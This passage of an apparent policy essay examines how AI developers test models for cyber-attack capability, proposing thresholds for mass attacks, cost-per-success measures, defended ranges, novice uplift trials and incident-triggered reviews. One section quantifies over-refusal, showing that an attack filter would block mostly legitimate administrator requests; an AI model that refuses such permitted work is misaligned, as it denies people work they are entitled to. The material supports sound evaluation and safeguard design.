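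A clause that combined these ideas might cover any model that lets one person with $10,000 break into 100 ordinary companies in a month, if no available model already does. This wording is an illustration, not a published proposal, and the numbers would need a lot of work. OpenAI might not need a new clause, since the definition of its High level already mentions removing bottlenecks to scaling. It would only need a test for that part.

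One objection is that tests of mundane attacks saturate. If every recent model can write a good phishing email, developers learn nothing from a threshold for phishing emails. This is a strong objection to scoring success but a weaker one to measuring cost, because costs can keep falling long after a test has become easy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved AISI's hardest range every time, but the newer model's typical run cost less than half as much. Cost matters most for mass attacks, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda also recommend adding economic measures to evaluations.

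If the clause compares a new model with those already available, it might seldom be triggered, because a cheap older model will often do the job nearly as well. That would be reasonable, since restricting the newest model would then do little good.

The more serious objection is that safeguards could block mostly legitimate work. Administrators routinely reset passwords, list accounts, log in to other machines and copy databases, and attackers do much the same once they are inside. Suppose a developer receives a million such requests from administrators and 1,000 from attackers. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks only 1% of the administrators' would stop 900 malicious requests and 10,000 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests would be legitimate. This is less of a problem for requests for a working browser exploit, because far fewer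 people have an innocent reason to make them.

Safeguards against mass attacks would therefore have to work differently from refusals. A developer could watch for accounts that act against many unrelated organisations and ask their owners for proof of permission. This is an inference from how such attacks work, and a company that manages computers for 500 small businesses would look much the same as an attacker. Identity checks might help. Anterola and colleagues assume that these would keep out about 99% of the least skilled attackers but almost no state-backed ones, who can pose as legitimate customers. They have no measurements to support those figures, but the pattern is plausible, and the least skilled attackers carry out most mass attacks.

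### Ranges with and without defenders

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold based on The Last Ones, a simulated intrusion. A model would attempt it a fixed number of times, with 100 million tokens per attempt. The developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if the statistical lower bound on the model's completion rate was above zero. In practice, a single complete run would be enough, because even one success puts that bound above zero.

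This is a sensible minimum. It doesn't require a novel exploit, an outside tester can check it, and it would apply to developers that have no cyber threshold of their own. But the leading models passed it months ago, and so did the downloadable Kimi K3. A developer can't use it to judge whether its next model is more dangerous than its last. Anterola and colleagues suggest higher levels for that purpose, with separate measures for finding flaws, writing exploits and completing whole intrusions.

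Adding a defender would make ranges harder and more realistic. Rodriguez and colleagues list defences and simulated users among the conditions that good tests should include, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has already tried an AI defender. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) argues for a related change, testing whether AI can help security teams detect, investigate and stop an intruder. CrowdStrike has an interest in the answer because it sells security products and says it has better data for such tests than AI developers do. Still, evaluators can't judge the balance between attackers and defenders if they test only the attackers.

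CrowdStrike also wants tests to suit each customer, because a bank and a hospital face different threats. That would help customers choose a product, but a developer can't apply a capability threshold that changes with each customer.

When a test includes an active defender, the score depends on both the model and the defender. If a model completes 60% of its attacks this year and its successor completes 40% next year, the successor may be worse or the defender may have improved. Evaluators could solve this by running every new model against the same version of the defender, with a separate test against a current one.

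A defended range could also make testing less representative of ordinary companies, as AISI's and OpenAI's harder tests did. A model's poor score against an alert defender is weak evidence of how much danger it poses to a small business with nobody watching its network. Evaluators should keep running the easy, undefended range even after every model can finish it, and report the cost per success. The extra runs cost little because the models finish quickly.

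### Trials with novices

None of these ranges measures uplift, so a threshold based on help for novices needs separate evidence of how much a model helps them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers broadly agree that help for non-experts is one of two core concerns, along with fully automated attacks.

The obvious design is to randomly assign inexperienced volunteers to use the new model, the previous model or only ordinary tools, then count how many in each group complete an intrusion on a simulated network. RAND's work comes close, but its later round recruited no new novices. The group with the previous model matters most because comparing it with the new model's group shows what releasing the new model would change.

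Such trials need more people, and so cost more, when the effect is smaller. If the new model raised the share of successful novices from 10% to 50%, about 20 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 in each group. A small trial that finds no clear difference therefore rules out only a very large effect.

A trial with 600 people might also not finish before the next model appears. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of GPT-6 Astra. Volunteers may also have less to do as agents improve. If the agent completes the whole attack after one request, the trial measures little more than whether people can install software, and an ordinary cyber range would produce nearly the same result for much less money.

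Novices may not be the best people to test. If CrowdStrike is right that moderately skilled groups gain the most from AI, developers would probably learn more about organised crime from a trial with security professionals with a few years' experience than from one with novices.

### Incident data as a reason to look again

The Frontier Model Forum already advises developers to update their threat models, their accounts of how attackers might use AI, as incident reports and other intelligence come in. It doesn't specify which incidents should lead to a review. Developers could commit to a review whenever investigators confirm an AI-assisted intrusion that relied on an ability no current test measures. This rule is an inference from the cases in the previous section. Under it, the FortiGate campaign would have prompted tests of how well a model can use stolen device settings and passwords,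 and the AI-built zero-day would have prompted tests of logic errors in login checks, in addition to errors in how programs handle memory.

Breach data arrive too late to be the main trigger, because a developer that waited for breaches to increase would be responding to a model two or three generations old. The developer's own records of misuse are available much sooner, and Anterola and colleagues hope that the incident reporting required by European and Californian law will also improve the data.

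Because of this delay, incident data should be able to add tests but not remove safeguards. A confirmed attack is strong evidence of what attackers can do, but the absence of confirmed attacks may only mean that nobody has detected them or that the model is too new for them to have surfaced. A single incident should prompt evaluators to review what they test, but it shouldn't change the weights automatically, because the attackers who are discovered are often the careless ones who leave their plans on public servers.

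### Rare and severe attacks

Weights based on expected harm could lead evaluators to neglect rare disasters, which are hard to estimate and easy to miss in an average. For example, in their July 2026 table, Anterola and colleagues put zero-day chains at 0.1% of the added harm. They didn't suggest dividing test budgets that way, but a developer that had done so would have spent almost nothing on testing for the abilities OpenAI found in Astra two months later.

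Thresholds are easy to reweight. Since meeting any one condition is enough to cross a threshold, developers can add a condition about mass attacks and keep all the existing ones about exploits. A model that could take down a power grid would still trigger the strongest safeguards, even if it helped little with phishing.

Tests compete for time and money, but some of the current ones could be replaced. Three of OpenAI's six automated tests for Astra consist entirely of flaws in JavaScript engines. OpenAI could replace one of them with flaws in VPN gateways and business software, which attackers exploit more often than browsers, and another with a cyber range full of weak passwords and excessive permissions. It would still have the third, as well as its expert-led attacks on a real browser and operating system. This swap is an inference from OpenAI's list and Google's count of zero-days exploited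 in real attacks, not a published proposal.

Critics' tests have gaps too. None of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's 100 questions for chat assistants concerned getting into a system or moving from machine to machine. Test designers tend to include what is easy to ask and mark. A developer could guard against this by listing, next to each published result, the attack steps its tests left out.
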